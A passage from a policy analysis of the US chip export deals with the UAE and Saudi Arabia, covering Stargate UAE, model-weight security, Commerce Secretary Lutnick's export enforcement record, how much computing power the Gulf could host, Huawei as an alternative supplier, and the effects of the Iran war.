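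Warren's letter quotes a Wall Street Journal report that American agencies had intercepted communications showing that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. This is evidence of intent, and the letter does not allege that China succeeded. Just Security argues that protecting model weights in the Gulf may now be harder, because the American government has less visibility and legal authority there than it had under the licences.

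Moolenaar wanted companies to train all frontier models in the United States and to keep the weights "physically and legally under U.S. control". Read strictly, this would make it difficult to serve those models from Abu Dhabi. But in November 2026 BIS removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS had never enforced the rule, so the removal didn't end a working protection, though it took away a tool BIS could have used.

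American operators are probably the best safeguard against theft, because OpenAI and its competitors have strong commercial reasons to protect their own models. But neither government has published the campus's security standards, and even highly motivated companies might still be unable to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

### Lutnick's record on smuggling

Most of these safeguards depend on the Commerce Department acting when it finds a problem. At the June 2025 hearing, Lutnick presented his department as tough on violators, crediting BIS and the Justice Department with 22 criminal convictions, 32 arrests and the seizure of goods worth more than $185 million. Those figures were for export enforcement in general, and he did not say how many cases involved AI chips.

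In November 2026, Lutnick's record came under attack from inside the administration. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump had approved curbs on these sales three times and Lutnick had stalled them. The plan was to crack down on companies suspected of diverting chips, according to Business Standard's *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce's delay had frustrated him, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026).

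On 12 November, Curi (2026) reported in *Trump sticks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick despite Nvidia inaction* that Trump stood by Lutnick. Hours later, Reuters cited unnamed sources in reporting that the White House was considering removing him (*White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s ouster amid Nvidia export concerns*, 2026). Lutnick has kept his job so far.

Former officials then described "chaos" and "micromanaging" at the Commerce Department and alleged that it had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, CBS News reported in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). A source told the broadcaster in December that smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI, according to *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026).

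Lutnick has not yet answered these allegations under oath. He agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then backed out. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called this "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to testify, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Scott also told Nvidia, the server maker Super Micro Computer and a company called Megaspeed to preserve their documents. The White House then said Lutnick would accept a new date. He is now due to testify under oath on 17 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026).

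This scrutiny is about exports to China, and it does not show that anyone diverted chips from the Gulf deals. When BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, it singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as diversion risks. The omission of Gulf countries doesn't show that they pose no risk, because BIS already required licences there for buyers outside the UAE's approved list. The allegations still matter for the Emirati deal because the July rule replaced checks before shipment with enforcement afterwards. If Lutnick's department was slow to act on evidence of smuggling elsewhere, it might also be slow to act in Abu Dhabi.

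## Do the deals put too much advanced computing power in the Gulf?

Some critics would object to the deals even if no chip or model reached China. They worry that the Gulf states could host too much of the world's computing power and gain too much influence over the American companies that rely on it. The Gulf's share is still small at the end of 2026, but the plans are large, and the July 2026 rule put no limit on how many chips the UAE's approved buyers can import.

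### How big is 5 gigawatts?

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated in May 2025 that 5 gigawatts could support about 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 2 kilowatts per chip. The chip uses about half of this, and the rest powers the other parts of the server, the network and the cooling.

At the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year, the campus would take five years to fill, even if every chip sent to the UAE went there. The ceiling reportedly ran only until 2027, so three years of imports would have filled about 3 gigawatts of it. The 35,000 GB300s that Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill less than 3% of the campus.

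In May 2025, The National's *How Stargate UAE outsizes the world's largest data centres* (2025) predicted that the 1-gigawatt first stage would be the largest AI data centre anywhere. American companies have since caught up. The research group Epoch AI tracks data centres using satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and it ranks them by the power available to their computing hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana had reached about 1,037 megawatts by November 2026. Several sites under construction will be much bigger:

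| Site | Location | Planned power for computing | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater | Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | 1,000 MW | January 2028 |

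The full 5-gigawatt campus would still be more than twice the size of any of these. However, it is unclear whether the 5 gigawatts includes cooling, which Epoch leaves out of its ranking. If it does, the computing hardware would get about 3.6 to 4.2 gigawatts. The comparison is also a little unfair because the full campus is a long-term plan, while construction has already started at the other sites. Developers in Utah have a plan for 9 gigawatts, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, though lawsuits and local opposition have delayed it.

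The annual ceiling also looks smaller now. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that one American company was adding more chips in 2026 than the UAE would have received in a year.

The Gulf's share of world computing power is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the finished 1-gigawatt cluster will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, so the cluster would be about a tenth of that total. Figures in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) imply a total of about 44 million by July 2026, which would bring the cluster's share below 5%. The total is growing quickly, so the share should be lower still by 2028.

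A small share of the world's computing power can be enough to train a very capable model. Stargate UAE would have almost twice the computing power of Colossus 2, the most powerful data centre now running, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. The Gulf would not rival the United States, but whoever controlled the chips could train a model comparable to today's best if they also had the researchers and the data.

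### Who would control the chips?

At Stargate UAE, several parties would each control something the others need. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. The land and electricity supply are under Emirati jurisdiction, and American export law still applies to the chips.

In a dispute, Washington could stop further shipments by taking G42 off the approved list or by letting its approval lapse in April 2027. OpenAI and Oracle, as the operators, could withdraw their staff and delete their models. The UAE could stop paying for chips, suspend its investments in America, cut the power or, in the extreme case, seize the hardware.

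Seized chips would keep working at least for a while, but the UAE would lose access to new ones and to Nvidia's software updates and repairs. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a cluster without new chips would soon fall behind. Seizing the chips would also scare off the foreign companies the UAE has spent years attracting. Seizure is therefore unlikely unless relations with Washington collapse.

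A more realistic worry is quiet influence, because a company that serves many of its customers from Abu Dhabi would have a good reason to lobby Washington on the UAE's behalf. Just Security expects the July rule to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. The UAE's influence through OpenAI is limited because the company has larger sites in the United States and could manage without one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, though five gigawatts would be harder to give up.

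The UAE can use chips without hosting them. Epoch AI lists G42 as a user of Lake Mariner, a data centre in New York State. The American government has jurisdiction over the building and its power supply, so there is no risk of the UAE seizing the chips.

### The critics' case

Eight Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio four days after the campus announcement. Senate Democrats (2025) argued that AI chips were already scarce, with Nvidia's Blackwell processors sold out until the end of the year. They said filling the Gulf's orders would probably make American customers wait longer, and start-ups would suffer most. They also feared that companies would eventually move their data centres to whichever country paid the most.

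The argument about scarcity made sense when the senators expected the sale of "millions" of chips, but the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain together came to only about a tenth of what SpaceXAI alone was adding in 2026. Many of the chips in the UAE will also serve American companies. The senators' claim that the deals would help the two countries "rival the United States" in AI infrastructure within a few years also looks wrong on current plans.

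The offshoring argument is that the United States could gradually lose its share of data centres, as it did with chip manufacturing. In July 2025 Warren and the Republican senator Mike Rounds asked Lutnick and Rubio to encourage companies to keep most of their computing infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States. The senators compared AI with chip manufacturing, where America's share of world production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

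The deals have not put too much advanced computing power in the Gulf so far. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of US output by the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the five largest sites under construction are all American. But chip manufacturing took decades to move abroad, so a year and a half of good figures can't show whether computing power will follow. Warren and Rounds wanted a rule to act as a backstop if the trend changed, and the July rule for the UAE does not do this.

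Moolenaar also proposed limits on the concentration of computing power in a June 2025 letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Large American cloud companies would keep no more than 49% of their advanced computing power overseas. No country without a defence treaty with the United States, such as the UAE, would host more than 10% of the world's computing power for training frontier models.

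Moolenaar also wanted agreements to cap total computing power rather than the number of chips, because chips keep improving. Epoch projects that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would provide the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, and the next 800 megawatts about 1.77 million, which is seven times the computing power for four times the electricity. A fixed limit of 500,000 chips a year would therefore allow more computing power each year.

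Moolenaar wanted the limits partly for safety. He argued that a secure American lead would give Washington more room to impose safeguards on powerful AI, and that partners should not become "independent centers of frontier AI development". If a Gulf state could train frontier models on its own, the United States would need its cooperation to slow AI development. This is the best argument for caring about the concentration of computing power in the Gulf even if the UAE remains a loyal partner.

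Other objections concern how the two governments might use AI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies without competitive national elections, and the eight senators warned that AI could "supercharge mass surveillance" and help with cyberattacks and weapons. They asked for human rights protections. The July rule instead let Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive chips without a licence.

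A limit on the size of the campus would do little to prevent government surveillance. A government needs far less than a gigawatt to analyse its citizens' messages or camera footage, and it could do much of the work with rented models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has boasted that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Anyone worried about surveillance should want conditions on what the chips and models may be used for, but neither government has published any.

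### The supporters' case

Supporters of the deals point to the Gulf's money and electricity. Epoch estimates that Stargate UAE will cost about $38 billion. The Gulf states are among the few investors that can spend that much on one project, and they also have cheap energy. Just Security reports that, before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took around 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. The energy advantage has limits, though. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

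The promise of matching investment directly addresses the offshoring argument, because a deal that adds as much capacity in America as in the UAE can't move most of that capacity abroad. But this works only if the Emirati money pays for data centres that nobody would otherwise have built, and American companies were already building at a record pace.

Supporters also argue that selling chips keeps the Gulf dependent on the United States. G42 has given up Huawei, and replacing its Nvidia hardware and American partners would be slow and expensive. This gives Washington influence for as long as the Gulf wants newer chips. But OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia also come to depend on the Gulf for customers and capital.

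### Would China have supplied the Gulf instead?

David Sacks and other supporters warned that if Washington turned the Gulf states away, they would buy from China. Given G42's history with Huawei, the UAE might plausibly have wanted to, but Huawei could not have supplied anything close to what the Americans promised.

Huawei can't meet demand even in China, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The company recently raised the price of one of its main AI chips by 60%, citing tight component supplies. Leading Chinese companies such as DeepSeek still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train their models.

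The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets almost three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies that its output is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly finds that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

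Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The first stage of Stargate UAE should have three times as much computing power for only slightly more electricity. Huawei would have to supply the equivalent of 25 Horingers to match the computing power of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt.

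Huawei's exports are at an early stage. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was exploring markets in Malaysia and Egypt, and Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported similar interest in Latin America. These reports indicate ambition rather than large deliveries. But Huawei's sales are growing. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) forecasts chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before.

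A weaker version of Sacks's argument is more convincing. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in one data centre, so Beijing could probably have found enough chips for a modest site in Abu Dhabi if it cared enough about the relationship. Chinese AI companies would have gone without those chips. The possibility of Chinese supply is a reason for Washington to sell the Gulf some chips, but not to sell it 500,000 a year or remove the limit.

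American chip sales to China also affect the argument. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would let it build data centres around the world that compete with American ones. If Washington sells China fewer chips, it has less reason to worry about China supplying the Gulf.

### What the Iran war changed

The campus's planners had presented the Gulf as a safe place to build. The war with Iran began in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed in July, according to Just Security.

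Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April its armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed the site. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

The war has weakened the financial case for building data centres in the Gulf. Just Security's analysis assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing 0.5% of capital spending. Under these assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn lower returns than one in the United States. The insurance would cost Stargate UAE about $190 million a year, based on Epoch's estimate of the project's cost. The delay would turn the UAE's two-month lead in building time into a four-month lag.

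Those assumptions are fairly mild for a country under missile attack, and they leave out the difficulty of recruiting. Many of the UAE's AI workers could easily leave, since only about 15% were educated in the country where they work, compared with nearly 70% of AI workers in the United States. But commercial investors are not the only ones paying, and the Emirati government might accept low returns for strategic reasons.

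According to Reuters's sources, the UAE is now likely to spread the later stages across the country instead of building everything on one campus. Officials are also considering underground buildings and air defences. Separate sites would be harder to destroy, but they would not reduce political concentration because they would all remain under the same government. Inspectors would also have more places to visit. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

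### What G42 and Humain have built

As of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI listed no operating capacity at Stargate UAE. It projected that the first two buildings, totalling 200 megawatts, would be running by 1 December, but its latest detailed satellite image was a year old and showed both only partly complete. The projection relied heavily on comparison with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, and that project was more than a year late.

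More recent evidence is encouraging but vague. Just Security reported in July that satellite images showed continued progress despite the fighting. In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026 but had given no exact date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Epoch's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. It saw no construction beyond the first two buildings in the November 2025 image.

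Saudi Arabia's plans have grown even larger. Humain now wants more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a story in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. It is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, that would pay for about 66 megawatts, or roughly 1% of the plan.
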